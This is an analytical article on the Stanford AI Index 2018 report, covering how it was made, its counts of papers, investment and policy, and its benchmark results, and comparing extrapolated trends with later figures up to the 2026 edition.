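# The Stanford AI Index 2018 report and its picture of AI progress

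## What the 2018 report was and how it was made

*The AI Index 2018 Annual Report*, by Shoham, Perrault and colleagues (2018), collects statistics on the state of artificial intelligence (AI). A Stanford-led committee published it on 12 December 2018 as the second edition of the yearly AI Index. The report's charts cover research papers, university courses, start-up funding, job openings, patents, press coverage, parliamentary debates and AI systems' scores on standard tests. Most of the charts end in 2017 or 2018, about four years before ChatGPT brought AI to a mass audience.

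### Origins and backers

The Index grew out of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a long-term Stanford project. Eric Horvitz, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, set it up in 2014, and he and his wife, Mary Horvitz, endowed it. AI100 reviews the field periodically, and its first review, in 2016, covered the likely effects of AI on city life in 2030. According to Stanford News' *Stanford-led artificial intelligence index tracks emerging field*, which announced the first edition in 2017, AI100's faculty director, Russ Altman, wanted more continuous figures to accompany the reviews. Yoav Shoham, an emeritus professor of computer science at Stanford, conceived the index and assembled a committee. Shoham complained that people were "flying blind" when they discussed AI, because they lacked the data to judge how much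 was going on. The 2018 report similarly says its mission is to "ground the conversation about AI in data", and names policymakers, researchers, executives, journalists and the general public as its readers.

Shoham, of Stanford, chaired the nine-person 2018 committee. The other members were Juan Carlos Niebles and John Etchemendy, also of Stanford; Raymond Perrault of the research institute SRI International; Erik Brynjolfsson of MIT; Barbara Grosz of Harvard; Jack Clark of the AI developer OpenAI; James Manyika of the consultancy McKinsey; and Terah Lyons of the Partnership on AI, a consortium of companies and non-profits. Google, Microsoft and Bytedance, the Chinese company behind the news app Toutiao, provided start-up money in addition to AI100's funding.

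Some of these organisations appear in the report. McKinsey ran the survey of AI use in business. All four 2018 entries in the list of tasks on which machines had matched people came from Google, its subsidiary DeepMind, Microsoft or OpenAI. The people and companies behind the Index had a stake in the field it measured, though this doesn't prove bias, since those firms did much of the leading work at the time.

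### What the report contained

Most of the report is data on the volume of AI activity and on technical performance. Stanford HAI's *The 2018 AI Index Report* (2018), a web page of the Stanford institute that hosts the Index, describes these two kinds of data as "how much" and "how good". A shorter part, "other measures", covers government initiatives, some composite indicators and the list of human-level milestones. Three outside experts comment under the heading "What's Missing?", and an appendix explains the methods.

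An activity count measures how much work, money or attention goes into AI, not the quality of the systems. For example, attendance at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, was 20 times higher in 2018 than in 2012. That is good evidence of interest in machine learning, but it doesn't show whether the methods presented there worked.

Researchers measure quality with a benchmark, a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, used to compare systems over time. In the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, a system answers multiple-choice questions from school science exams (such as which of four technologies is the most recent) and earns a point for each correct answer. Such a score means little to an outsider without a human baseline, the score of a particular group of people on the same task. When Google tested a system for grading prostate cancer, the baseline was the 61% average accuracy of US board-certified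 general pathologists. A panel of specialists would presumably have scored higher. A benchmark reaches saturation when systems score so close to the highest achievable score that the test can no longer distinguish between them. This happened with ImageNet, a contest in labelling photographs, where the best error rate had dropped below 3% by 2016. The contest ended the following year.

The 2017 edition relied heavily on North American figures, which the committee attributed to a shortage of partners elsewhere. For 2018, the committee broke many of the old measures down by country and added patents, downloads of robot software, the government overview and two more benchmarks: COCO, which tests whether a system can trace the outlines of objects in photographs, and GLUE, a set of language tasks. The group also took its first snapshot of diversity in the field, as Stanford News noted in *A Stanford-led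 survey of trends in artificial intelligence finds advances*.

The appendix is probably the most valuable part for anyone checking the report years later. It gives the sources, search terms and known defects of each series, and links to the underlying figures for nearly every graph. It notes, for instance, that nearly every university told the committee that enrolment in AI courses depended more on how many places it could offer than on how many students wanted one. The important exception is the data on start-ups and venture capital, which the committee could not release because they came from a proprietary database, VentureSource.

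The overall finding was the same as the year before. AI activity was rising nearly everywhere, and technical performance was improving across the board.

### Testing a report that made no forecasts

Shoham and colleagues make no numerical forecasts in the report. The policy pages include figures about the future, but these are governments' own plans, such as the European Commission's goal of €20 billion of investment in AI research over ten years. The report also includes a few remarks about the future without numbers. For example, the committee quoted Sam Bowman of New York University, who thought that BERT, a language model Google had released weeks earlier, would probably become the standard baseline for near-future work on language.

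One can still test such a report. Readers tend to extend a chart of steady growth into the future, and later data show whether they would have been right. To run the test, one picks a series, chooses a rule for extending it, calculates the value for a later year and compares it with the actual figure.

The 2018 report put attendance at NeurIPS, the largest AI conference, at 4.8 times its 2012 level, which works out to growth of about 30% a year over six years (1.3⁶ ≈ 4.8). Continuing at that rate would have meant 30% more people in 2019. A straight-line projection, which adds the same number of people every year, would have given only 13% more. *The AI Index 2019 Annual Report* (Perrault, Shoham and colleagues, 2019) gave the expected rise as 41%, higher than either projection.

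The comparison is reliable only if the two editions used the same counts, and evidently they did not. A 41% rise from 4.8 times the 2012 level gives just under seven times that level, yet Perrault and colleagues put the growth since 2012 at over 800%. Organisers also book their venues more than a year ahead, which limits attendance whatever the demand. Anyone who extends the trend and gets a wrong result is responsible for the error, because the committee never promised that the trend would last. The State of AI Report, a separate annual survey, takes more risk by making predictions each year and grading them afterwards, as Benaich (2026) explains in *The State of AI Report 2026*.

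### The AI Vibrancy Index

The committee did try to reduce the liveliness of the whole field to one number. Its AI Vibrancy Index combined three series: AI papers published, enrolment in introductory AI and machine-learning courses, and venture capital investment in AI start-ups. Papers, students and dollars have no common unit, so the committee divided each series by its own 2010 value, which sets all three to 1 in that year, and then gave them equal weight:

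V(t) = ⅓ × [ P(t)/P(2010) + E(t)/E(2010) + I(t)/I(2010) ]

Here P stands for papers, E for enrolment and I for investment. Even with equal weights, the series that has grown fastest has the most influence on an average of this kind. The following invented numbers show the effect.

| Series (invented figures) | 2010 | 2017 | 2017 relative to 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 10,000 | 15,000 | 1.5 |
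| Students enrolled | 1,000 | 4,000 | 4 |
| Venture investment | $1 billion | $12 billion | 12 |

The index for 2017 is (1.5 + 4 + 12) ÷ 3, or about 5.8, and investment accounts for roughly three quarters of the rise. Suppose that a year later the number of papers has doubled to 30,000, enrolment is unchanged, and investment has fallen by a quarter to $9 billion. The index falls to 5.3 because the drop in investment outweighs the doubling of papers. If the committee had multiplied the three ratios and taken the cube root, equal percentage changes would have counted equally, and the index for this invented field would have risen by about 14%.

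Shoham and colleagues acknowledged that investment largely drove the Vibrancy Index, and encouraged readers to download the data and choose their own weights. The problem was already visible in the 2017 edition, in which VentureBeat, a technology news site, noted slight declines in both venture investment in AI and the Vibrancy Index. The enrolment figures also came from only a few US universities, and the investment figures covered US start-ups, although the report aimed to be global.

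A year later the committee introduced a different instrument, the Global AI Vibrancy Tool. Perrault and colleagues describe it as covering over 28 countries and 34 metrics in three groups: research and development, the economy, and inclusion. Each metric is scored from 0 to 100, and the reader sets the weights. They found the idea of a single ranking of countries tempting but "notoriously tricky". The new tool compares countries, whereas the old index tracked the whole field over time, so it is not really a continuation. Stanford HAI's website still listed the tool in 2026.

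### Gaps in the data

Francesca Rossi, of IBM and the University of Padova, wrote in "What's Missing?" that question-answering systems were useful but could not sustain a dialogue, and that common sense and deep language understanding remained unsolved. She wanted measures of both. She suggested tracking work on causality by counting papers on the subject at AI conferences, since a system that finds correlations can predict an outcome without showing how to change it. She also proposed counting systems that support a human decision-maker instead of replacing one.

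Rodney Brooks, a robotics researcher at MIT, objected to the report's chart of industrial robot shipments. He pointed out that these robots contain very little or no AI, so their shipments are a poor measure of AI progress. He would have preferred to track drones, which use AI to map their surroundings, or the Roomba vacuum cleaner, which he described as the most shipped robot ever. The committee partly concedes the point in the appendix, where it says it could not tell what share of industrial robots ran AI software.

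Toby Walsh, of UNSW Sydney and TU Berlin, asked for figures on investment by governments and large companies, preferably broken down by country, and on the development and military use of autonomous weapons.

Later editions met some of these requests. Walsh got the clearest answer in the 2019 edition, which has a section on autonomous weapons with data from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute on the types in use and the countries that had deployed them. Its chapter on national strategies is further from what Walsh had asked for, because it counts the topics in policy documents and not the money behind them. New data on self-driving cars, which certainly depend on AI, partly answered Brooks's objection. In California, more than 500 of them drove over 2 million miles in 2018. For Rossi, there were additional tests of language and reasoning, but the highlights of the 2019 edition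 include no measure of sustained dialogue or causal reasoning.

Two further gaps, which none of the three experts raised, matter more in hindsight. The first is that the 2018 report had no data series for training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into producing a model. The nearest thing was a chart of the minutes needed to train an image classifier, which can fall just because engineers use more machines at once. A year later, Perrault and colleagues reported that the compute behind AI results had doubled every two years before 2012 and every 3.4 months after, or more than elevenfold a year. Anyone extending the 2018 report's performance curves therefore could not see from it how fast one of the main causes of that progress was growing.

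The 2018 report had no data series on safety either. The 2019 edition began to cover related questions. It counted the principles that appeared in 59 documents on AI ethics, and it included a survey in which 19% of large companies reported taking steps to reduce risks from algorithms they could not explain. Both figures are based on what organisations wrote or said they were doing, so they do not measure how AI systems behave.

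### Reception in the press

Journalists mostly welcomed the report. In its newsletter, VentureBeat urged subscribers to read all of it because it was one of very few attempts at a comprehensive view of the AI industry. MIT Sloan's *New report details growing global interest in artificial intelligence* concentrated on the wider geographical coverage. Statt (2018), in The Verge's *The AI boom is happening all over the world*, called the hard data "fantastic" but added that it did not settle questions about automation, policing and warfare. He also took the data to show how the field "is projected to grow in the future", although the committee had made no such projection.

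Gizmodo Australia went further and treated the rise in downloads of robot software as new evidence of a coming wave of automation that would threaten jobs. Downloads are weak evidence for this, since a download need not lead to a working robot or a lost job. The article also quotes Brynjolfsson, who expected "vastly greater capabilities" within a few years and substantial effects on manufacturing, but said this was a personal view and not part of the report. Shoham sounded more doubtful that month, telling Stanford News that "machines can't even come close" on creativity, fairness and emotions.

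## Counts of research, investment and government attention

Most of the 2018 report consists of activity counts, and the totals depend on what the counters chose to include. The clearest example is the number of AI papers, which Shoham and colleagues counted in two ways.

### Papers and citations

The yearly number of AI papers rose eightfold between 1996 and 2017, while the number of computer science papers rose sixfold. Both counts come from Scopus, Elsevier's database of nearly 70 million academic documents. The Index team identified AI papers by searching titles, abstracts and keywords for "artificial intelligence". This search is easy to repeat but crude. It misses papers on neural networks that never use the term, and it includes papers that mention it only in passing. Also, when the term becomes popular, more authors put it in their abstracts, so the count rises even if their research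 hasn't changed.

The committee used Elsevier's own count to compare regions. Elsevier used software to extract 20,000 candidate terms from AI books, course syllabi, patents and news articles, and reviewers cut these to 797 keywords by hand. Searching by keyword alone returned too many irrelevant papers, such as biology papers about neural networks, so Elsevier trained a classifier on 1,500 hand-picked AI papers to remove the false matches. This left more than 600,000 papers.

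Elsevier's totals were about twice those in the 2017 edition, which had also used Scopus, and about half those in a report by Tsinghua University in Beijing, which used a different database, Web of Science. The highest count of the same literature was therefore about four times the lowest, so the absolute number of AI papers is hardly worth quoting. Shares and growth rates are safer, as long as a method's errors are roughly the same across countries and years.

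In Elsevier's count for 2017, Europe had 28% of AI papers, China 25% and the US 17%. "Europe" here means 44 countries, and a paper with authors at Harvard and Oxford counts once for the US and once for Europe. Papers on neural networks grew by 3% a year from 2010 to 2014 and by 37% a year from 2014 to 2017, as research turned towards deep learning.

To compare influence, the committee used field-weighted citation impact, which it defined as follows:

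citation impact = average citations per AI author in the region ÷ average citations per AI author worldwide

A citation score of 1 is the world average. The US scored about 1.83, so its authors drew about 83% more citations than average. Europe stayed close to 1, and China's score rose by 44% between 2000 and 2016.

Data from the 2018 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) suggested that the US and China were much closer. Reviewers accepted 268 papers from the US and 265 from China. The acceptance rates were 29% and 21%, which implies that China submitted about a third more papers. AAAI was the only conference that could supply such figures, so the comparison covers only one event in one year. But citations take years to build up, and with hindsight the similar number of accepted papers was a better indicator of later developments.

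The choice of base year can matter as much as the method of counting. Shoham and colleagues reported that papers from Chinese government institutions had increased by 400% since 2007 and, two pages later, that they had "more than doubled" since 2009. Both statements can be true because Chinese output jumped around 2008, possibly as a result of a government science programme. Average growth was about 17% a year over the longer period and around 10% over the shorter one. If continued from 2017 to 2024, the higher rate would triple the number of papers and the lower rate would double it.

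### Research by 2026

In Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026*, China leads in publications, citations and patent grants. The paper count now comes from OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, and covers only English-language papers in computer science. The count rose from about 102,000 in 2013 to 258,000 in 2024.

China had 17.8% of the 2024 papers, Europe 11.1% and the US 7.3%. All three shares are far below those for 2017, but much of the drop is due to the 39% of papers that Stanford HAI could not assign to any country. Without those papers, the shares are roughly 29% for China, 18% for Europe and 12% for the US. This assumes that the unassigned papers have the same mix of countries as the rest, which may be false. The new edition also draws regional boundaries differently. China's lead over the US is too large for these problems to explain, but they may explain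 Europe's apparent decline. India, which the 2018 chart put under "Rest of World", had slightly more papers than the US.

China's lead in citations is compatible with the earlier finding about American influence because the two figures measure different things. The 2018 figure was an average per author, while the 2026 figure is a share of all citations: 20.6% for China, 19.5% for Europe and 12.6% for the US. The US still receives more citations per paper than China, but its lead among the 100 most-cited AI papers has shrunk. In 2021, 64 of those papers had American authors and 33 had Chinese authors, compared with 46 and 41 in 2024.

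Attendance at the main AI conferences reached about 101,000 in 2025, including 26,380 at NeurIPS. These totals include online attendees, so venue size no longer limits them as it did in 2018.

Patents are the least comparable series. In the 2018 report, the US had about 30% of AI patents in 2014, and South Korea and Japan had 16% each. The data stopped there because patent offices publish applications only after a long delay. In the 2026 edition, China has 74.2% of the AI patents granted in 2024 and the US has 12.1%. But the vertical scale of the 2018 chart runs up to 160,000 patent families, while Stanford HAI counts only 3,866 AI patents granted worldwide in 2010, so the earlier definition must have been much broader. Within the newer series, China's share rose from under 20% to 74% in about a decade, so the change in definition does not explain its rise. Patents granted in the US still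 receive over half of the citations to AI patents in later patents, which suggests that China's lead in number overstates its lead in influence.

### Investment

Venture capital funding for American AI start-ups grew 4.5-fold between 2013 and 2017, according to Shoham and colleagues, while venture funding as a whole roughly doubled. To identify AI companies, they took 4,477 names from the business database Crunchbase and found 1,096 of them in VentureSource. In a random sample of 109 of these companies, only 62% developed AI systems and the rest used them, so part of the funding growth was in companies that did not develop AI.

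Private investment in American AI companies reached $285.9 billion in 2025, according to Stanford HAI. That figure can't simply be added to the 2018 curve, because it includes private equity as well as venture capital and comes from a different data provider, Quid. Quid also has a continuous series from 2013 to 2025 for worldwide corporate investment in AI, which also includes mergers, minority stakes and public offerings. This series can show how well a reader in 2018 would have predicted later investment by extending the trend. From 2013 to 2017, this investment grew from $14.6 billion to $53.7 billion, or 39% a year.

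| Year | Trend of 2013–17 extended | Actual investment |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $198 billion | $361 billion |
| 2023 | $380 billion | $201 billion |
| 2025 | $730 billion | $582 billion |

The projection was much too low in 2021, nearly double the actual figure in 2023 and about a quarter too high in 2025. Growth over the whole period was close to the old trend, but it was so uneven that the projection's accuracy depends on the year chosen for the comparison. A few very large deals now also strongly affect the totals. OpenAI's $40 billion funding round in 2025 equaled 14% of that year's private investment in the US.

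China's private AI investment in 2025 was $12.4 billion, less than a twentieth of the American figure. The comparison leaves out Chinese government guidance funds, which are state-backed and invest for both profit and policy. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that these funds put $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. If all of that had been invested in the last ten of those years, it would average $18.4 billion a year, more than China's private investment in 2025.

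### Use by companies

The 2018 figures on AI in business come from an online McKinsey survey conducted in February of that year. McKinsey invited 20,466 people and got 2,135 replies, a response rate of about 10%. The respondents had all registered on McKinsey's website and volunteered for its research, and people whose companies used AI were presumably more likely to answer. Michael Chui of McKinsey said the survey showed that about half of companies had embedded AI in a business process. The survey's list of AI capabilities included robotic process automation, software that carries out routine office tasks, often by following fixed rules rather than using machine learning.

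In 2025, 88% of respondents to McKinsey's survey said that their organisation used AI in at least one business function, compared with about half in 2018. Adoption has risen, but the size of the rise is uncertain because the 2018 figure counted only AI embedded in standard processes and excluded pilot projects. Both figures are shares of respondents and don't measure how much work AI does. In the 2025 survey, scaled use of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence, was below 10% in nearly every business function.

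### Mentions in parliaments

To measure political attention, the McKinsey Global Institute searched the records of the US Congress and the British and Canadian parliaments for "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning". Mentions rose sharply in all three after 2016. Shoham and colleagues warned against comparing the countries because the counting methods differ. In the US data, a term counts once per event, however many members use it. In the British and Canadian data, each speech counts separately, even when a member speaks again after someone else. If ten members each made one speech about AI in the same debate, that would be one mention under the US method and ten under the other.

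The search also covered both chambers of the US Congress and both chambers and the committees of the UK Parliament, but only the House of Commons in Canada. It did not include the abbreviation "AI", so it would have missed more and more references as speakers became used to the abbreviation.

Stanford HAI's 2026 policy chapter also counts the witnesses who spoke about AI at congressional hearings, who rose from 5 in 2017 to 102 in 2025. Industry's share of them, which a count of mentions would not show, grew from 13% to 37%.

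### National plans

The 2018 report also has a table of government initiatives in the US, China and Europe. Its main entries are these:

| Government | Initiatives | Sums |
|---|---|---|
| US | National research strategy (2016); White House summit and Select Committee on AI (May 2018); AI Next, a programme of the military research agency DARPA (September 2018) | Over $2 billion for AI Next |
| EU | Declaration of cooperation and Commission communication (April 2018); proposed Digital Europe programme (June 2018) | €1.5 billion for 2018–20; €9.2 billion for 2021–27 |
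| France | National AI plan and two further reports (2018) | None given |
| UK | House of Lords reports (from 2016); AI Sector Deal (April 2018) | £950 million |
| China | Internet+ (2015); robot industry plan (2016–20); New Generation AI Development Plan (2017) | A target of a $14.7 billion AI market by 2018 |

The sums include both spending plans and a target for market size. The table also compares the $16.1 billion that Amazon spent on research and development in 2017 with $5.3 billion of US government science funding, although Amazon's figure covers all its research, not just AI.

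One line in the table wrongly gives the European Commission's goal as investing €20 billion in AI research over the next ten years. The Commission's *Artificial Intelligence for Europe* (2018) sets a target of at least €20 billion by the end of 2020 and then more than €20 billion *per year* over the following decade. EUbusiness gives the same figures in its account of the coordinated plan that member states later agreed. The actual target was more than ten times as large as the table's figure, and it covered private as well as public money. The error could have been caught at the time, because the Commission estimated that the EU was already investing €4–5 billion a year, so €20 billion over ten years would have been a cut of at least half.

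The table left out several countries that had their own AI plans. Japan and Canada are missing, but the Commission's document lists both among the countries that had adopted AI strategies. Germany is also missing, even though Toby Walsh mentions its €3 billion commitment a few pages later in his request for spending data. The committee did note that it had omitted other European initiatives.

Strategies have since spread well beyond rich countries. More than half of those adopted in 2024 came from emerging economies, including Ethiopia, Nigeria and Sri Lanka. Binding laws were a bigger change, because a strategy is only a statement of intent. In 2016 no G20 country had an AI law on record. By the end of 2025, G20 countries had passed 96 by Stanford HAI's count, including 25 in the US and 17 in South Korea. US states passed 150 in 2025 alone. The first bans under the EU's AI Act took effect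 in February 2025, and its rules for general-purpose models followed in August.

A count of laws leaves out rules issued by regulators. China has only one AI law in this series, yet in 2025 its regulators issued mandatory rules for labelling AI-generated content. The 2018 report gave little sign of the laws and rules that followed. The rise in mentions after 2016 showed that politicians were interested in AI, but not whether they would regulate or promote it.

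### China's goals for 2020, 2025 and 2030

China's 2017 plan contained the most specific goals in the table. China aimed to match the world's most advanced AI by 2020, to make major breakthroughs in AI theory and have AI driving industrial upgrading by 2025, and to be the world's major centre of AI innovation by 2030.

The plan's goals, as summarised in the table, include no measure of success, so any verdict depends on the evidence one chooses. China appears to have missed its goal of parity by 2020. American authors still had nearly twice as many of the most-cited papers in 2021. Judged by model performance, China reached approximate parity about five years late. DeepSeek's R1 briefly matched the best American model in February 2025. The lead then changed hands several times, and in March 2026 the top American model was ahead by only 2.7%.

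The 2025 goal is harder to judge. China's 41 papers among the 100 most-cited of 2024 suggest important research, though high citation counts do not prove breakthroughs in theory. In 2025, 88% of respondents in Greater China said their organisations used AI, the same as the worldwide figure. China also installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, but as Rodney Brooks objected in 2018, such robots may contain hardly any AI. Chinese industry has clearly taken up AI, but it is much less certain that AI is driving its upgrading.

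By December 2026 the strongest public models were American, and the best Chinese ones were some months behind. Part of China's progress may depend on American work. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had seen signs that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained its own model on the outputs of OpenAI's, a practice called distillation.

Computing capacity is the larger obstacle to the 2030 goal. China had 85 public or partly public AI supercomputers in 2025, compared with 41 in North America and 44 in Europe. But these figures don't account for the machines' size, and they exclude private clusters, which hold most of the world's large-scale AI capacity. Stanford HAI put the number of US data centres at 5,427, more than ten times as many as in any other country. Since 2022, the American government has also restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China.

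## Scores on standard tests

Shoham and colleagues measured quality by charting results on standard tests of vision and language. Unlike paper counts and funding, which can multiply for decades, most test scores have a fixed maximum. Anyone extrapolating the scores therefore had to consider both how fast they were rising and how much room was left for improvement.

### Labelling and outlining objects

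In the ImageNet contest, a system had to decide which of 1,000 object categories a photograph showed. The usual measure was top-5 accuracy, which gives credit if the right label is among the system's five best guesses. Until 2017, the organisers scored entries on a test set whose answers the contestants could not see. After the contest ended, the committee extended the curve with results from research papers, which used a public validation set from 2012.

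The switch makes the end of the curve less reliable. Researchers who can see the answers can train many versions of a model and publish the one that scores best. If ten versions are equally good, with a true accuracy of 97%, but luck spreads their scores between 96.8% and 97.2%, the published score will be 97.2%. The committee then recorded only each year's highest score, which added to the bias. A few tenths of a point would not have mattered in 2012, but by 2018 the best systems had less than 3 points left to gain.

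They gained less than two of those points over the next few years. AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021* (2021) puts the best top-5 accuracy at 98.8% for systems trained on extra photographs and 97.9% for the rest. On top-1 accuracy, which counts only the system's first guess, the best systems got about four in ten photographs wrong in December 2012 and still got about one in ten wrong in January 2021. Researchers had also begun to build harder versions of ImageNet that used drawings instead of photographs, or added fog and other distortions to the pictures.

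COCO, the test of tracing objects' outlines, had far more room for improvement. Its score, average precision, runs from 0 to 1. It depends on how many of the system's outlines match hand-drawn ones and how many objects the system misses, and is averaged over looser and stricter definitions of a match. The best score rose by 0.2, or 72%, between 2015 and 2018, which implies a rise from about 0.28 to 0.48. The percentage is a poor guide to future scores, because another 72% every three years would give 0.83 in 2021 and an impossible 1.4 in 2024. Another 0.2 would give 0.68 in 2021. These projections can't be checked directly against the next editions, because the 2019 edition switched to a different test, based on street scenes, and the 2021 edition used COCO only for locating people's bodies and poses.

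### Training time

The 2018 report also tracks how quickly a well-equipped team could train an ImageNet classifier. The record fell from 60 minutes in June 2017 to 30 and then 15 that November, 6.6 in July 2018 and 3.7 in November 2018. This is a 16-fold fall in about 17 months. Since 16 is 2⁴, the time halved four times, or once every 4.3 months. Extending that trend gives

T(m) = 3.7 minutes × ½^(m/4.3)

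where m is the number of months after November 2018. For July 2019, m is 8, and the projected time is about one minute.

The technical chapter of the AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019* gives 88 seconds for that month, so the projection was close but somewhat too fast. The two figures are not strictly comparable. The times in the 2018 report came from research papers, whose teams used whatever machines they had. The 2019 chart covers rented cloud computers and a target of 93% top-5 accuracy, but its 88-second figure comes from a separate competition, MLPerf, which sets a top-1 target. The 2021 edition gives MLPerf's best time for 2019 as 1.3 minutes, or 78 seconds. The 88-second figure may come from misreading 1.28 minutes as 1 minute 28 seconds.

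A year later the trend clearly no longer held. The formula gives about 9 seconds for July 2020, but the actual record was 47 seconds. The winning system used 4,096 specialised chips, up from 1,024 the year before. Total chip time more than doubled, from about 1,300 to 3,200 chip-minutes, although the chips were not necessarily of the same type. Much of the later speed came from using more hardware. Cost is a better measure of efficiency, because adding machines does not automatically lower it. According to the AI Index, training that had cost one team about $1,100 in October 2017 cost $7.43 in 2020.

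### Parsing and translation

Parsing means working out the grammatical structure of a sentence, such as which words form a noun phrase. The test uses *Wall Street Journal* sentences that linguists have already analysed. Its F1 score combines precision (P), the share of the system's phrases that are right, with recall (R), the share of the right phrases that it found:

F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

Between 2003 and 2018 the best parsing score rose by 9 points, or 10%, to near the maximum. The AI Index's 2019 chapter has no parsing chart. By then researchers were training models directly on tasks such as question answering, so parsing mattered less as a separate step.

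The translation chart uses BLEU, an automatic score that compares a system's output with translations by people. BLEU counts how many of the system's single words and sequences of two, three and four words also occur in the human version, and it penalises output that is too short. Suppose the human translator wrote "The minister resigned on Monday" and the system produced "The minister stepped down on Monday". The meaning is the same, but only four of the system's six words and two of its five word pairs match. BLEU is therefore unreliable for single sentences, though averages over many sentences correlate with human judgements.

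By this measure, English-to-German translation was 3.5 times as good in 2018 as in 2008, and German-to-English 2.5 times. These multiples mean little, because the scores come from an annual contest that uses different news articles each time. If one year's articles are harder, or the human translators word them less predictably, every system's score falls. This probably explains the drop in 2017, since Shoham and colleagues thought it unlikely that the systems had got worse. A change of articles could also account for part of a rise. A fair comparison would run old and new systems on the same text.

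The next edition replaced BLEU with another score, so the curve cannot be extended. The numbers are less useful than a comment printed beside the curve, in which Barry Haddow of the University of Edinburgh credited the best systems' success partly to the transformer, a neural-network design that also underlies BERT and OpenAI's GPT models.

### School science questions

The AI2 Reasoning Challenge has 7,787 questions, usually with four options. A system may choose several options, but it then earns only a fraction of the point. For example, it earns half a point if it chooses two options and one is right.

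Clark, Cowhey and colleagues (2018), in *Think you have Solved Question Answering?*, describe how they used two simple programs to separate the questions into an Easy Set and a Challenge Set. The first program searched a large collection of web text for sentences resembling the question and each answer. The second measured how strongly the words of the question and answer were associated:

association(x, y) = log [ p(x, y) ÷ ( p(x) p(y) ) ]

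Here p(x, y) is the probability that two phrases occur within ten words of each other, and p(x)p(y) is what that probability would be if the phrases were unrelated. "Barometer" and "pressure" often occur together, so the program could answer a question about what a barometer measures. It failed on a question about which property of a mineral you can determine just by looking, because "mineral" is strongly associated with "hardness" and the right answer is "luster". The 2,590 questions that both programs got wrong became the Challenge Set. They come from about the same school grades as the Easy Set, so they are not necessarily harder for children.

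Shoham and colleagues reported that the best Challenge Set score rose from 27% in April 2018 to 42% in November. The best Easy Set score rose less, from 63% to 69%. Guessing among four options gives 25%, so the first Challenge score was barely better than chance. In March 2023, GPT-4 scored 96.3% on the Challenge Set, which left little room to measure further progress on the test. The previous best was 86.5%. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), GPT-4 had 25 example questions in its prompt, whereas earlier records could have come from systems tuned for the test.

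Part of the apparent difficulty came from the way researchers ran the test. Borchmann (2024), in *In Case You Missed It*, points out that many of them had a language model rate each answer without seeing the alternatives. This method is poorly suited to a question such as where a sidewalk will feel hottest, because the answer depends on which places are listed. Showing all the options together shrank the gap between the two sets by a factor of up to six. Researchers still use the test for smaller models. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) includes the Challenge Set in English and in machine-translated Italian.

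### GLUE, BERT and GPT

GLUE averages scores on nine tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical or whether one sentence follows from another. In *GLUE*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) included tasks with little training data in order to favour models that carry knowledge from one task to another. The best score rose from 70.0 at the launch in spring 2018 to 80.5 by October. On that basis, the 2018 report stated that systems had closed about half the gap to a human level of roughly 90.

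Sam Bowman, one of GLUE's creators, told the committee that two major submissions had been milestones, but the report names only BERT. The other was almost certainly OpenAI's first GPT model. *BERT* (2018) gives official leaderboard scores of 72.8 for GPT and 80.5 for BERT. The smaller version of BERT had nearly the same architecture as GPT. The main difference was that BERT used the words on both sides of a gap to fill it in, while GPT used only the preceding words to predict the next one. BERT's method worked better on GLUE, but GPT turned out to be the more important model, because its method is the natural one for writing text and its successors include GPT-4.

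Bowman was right to expect BERT to become the standard baseline. The best GLUE system in May 2019 was a variant of BERT. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) designed *SuperGLUE* as a harder successor to GLUE, and they tried candidate tasks on a BERT-based system and dropped those that were too easy for it. Bowman was one of the designers, so this is not independent evidence. But Google began using BERT in its search engine in late 2019, and Microsoft soon did the same in Bing. *Utilizing BERT for Information Retrieval* (2024), a survey, shows that BERT was still used in search after GPT-style models had taken over most other language work.

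### Extending the language curves

A straight line through the first and last scores of 2018 gives very different results for the three language tests.

| Test | Scores in 2018 | Line extended to 2019 | Actual score in 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI2 Easy Set | 63% to 69% | 78% (September) | 85.4% |
| AI2 Challenge Set | 27% to 42% | 65% (September) | 67.7% |
| GLUE | 70.0 to 80.5 | 98 (May) | 83.9 |

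Only the Easy Set's curve was clearly too low compared with later scores. The Challenge Set's curve was nearly right for a year and then too high, since it would have reached 100% in early 2021, two years before GPT-4. The GLUE projection was much too high because it extrapolated from a 2018 gain that came mostly from one model, BERT.

GLUE nevertheless reached saturation quickly. Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, replaced the rough human estimate of 90 with a measured score of 87.1. They gave crowdworkers short instructions and 20 practice questions per task, and took the majority answer of five workers. Systems passed this mark in June 2019, about 13 months after GLUE's launch, and reached 88.4 by early July, still below the old estimate of 90. BERT easily beat the workers on the task of detecting duplicate questions, but it had trained on 364,000 examples.

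The top models also had weaknesses that the average did not show. On a separate set of sentence pairs, written by experts to test particular points of grammar and logic, they scored 0.42, compared with 0.80 for people. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) observes that researchers had come to treat GLUE and SuperGLUE as general markers of progress, although each is a particular collection of English tasks. Bowman told the AI Index in 2019 that "we haven't solved language understanding yet in any satisfying way".

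SuperGLUE lasted a little longer. It appeared in May 2019 with a human baseline of 89.8, and Google's T5 model scored 88.9 within five months. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus then gave a 90% chance that a model would reach 90 by May 2020. None did until around the end of that year, and in January 2021 Microsoft's DeBERTa led with 90.3. Its lead of 0.5 points over the human baseline was too small to mean much. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) reports that some of the human scores rest on samples of only 100 items. With 100 items, an accuracy near 90% has a standard error of 3 points. Averaged over eight such tasks, the error would still be about 1 point, twice DeBERTa's lead.

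### Newer tests

By the 2026 edition, tests designed to last for years were reaching saturation within months. The AI Index (2026) also describes contamination, in which test questions get into a model's training data and inflate its score. OpenAI had found parts of one benchmark in GPT-4's training data and left that benchmark out of its results. The 2026 edition also warns that up to 42% of the questions in some widely used tests are invalid, but that figure is probably misleading. The underlying chart is labelled "Precision@50", which normally means the share of actual faults among the 50 questions a method ranks as most suspect, not the share of faulty questions in the whole test.

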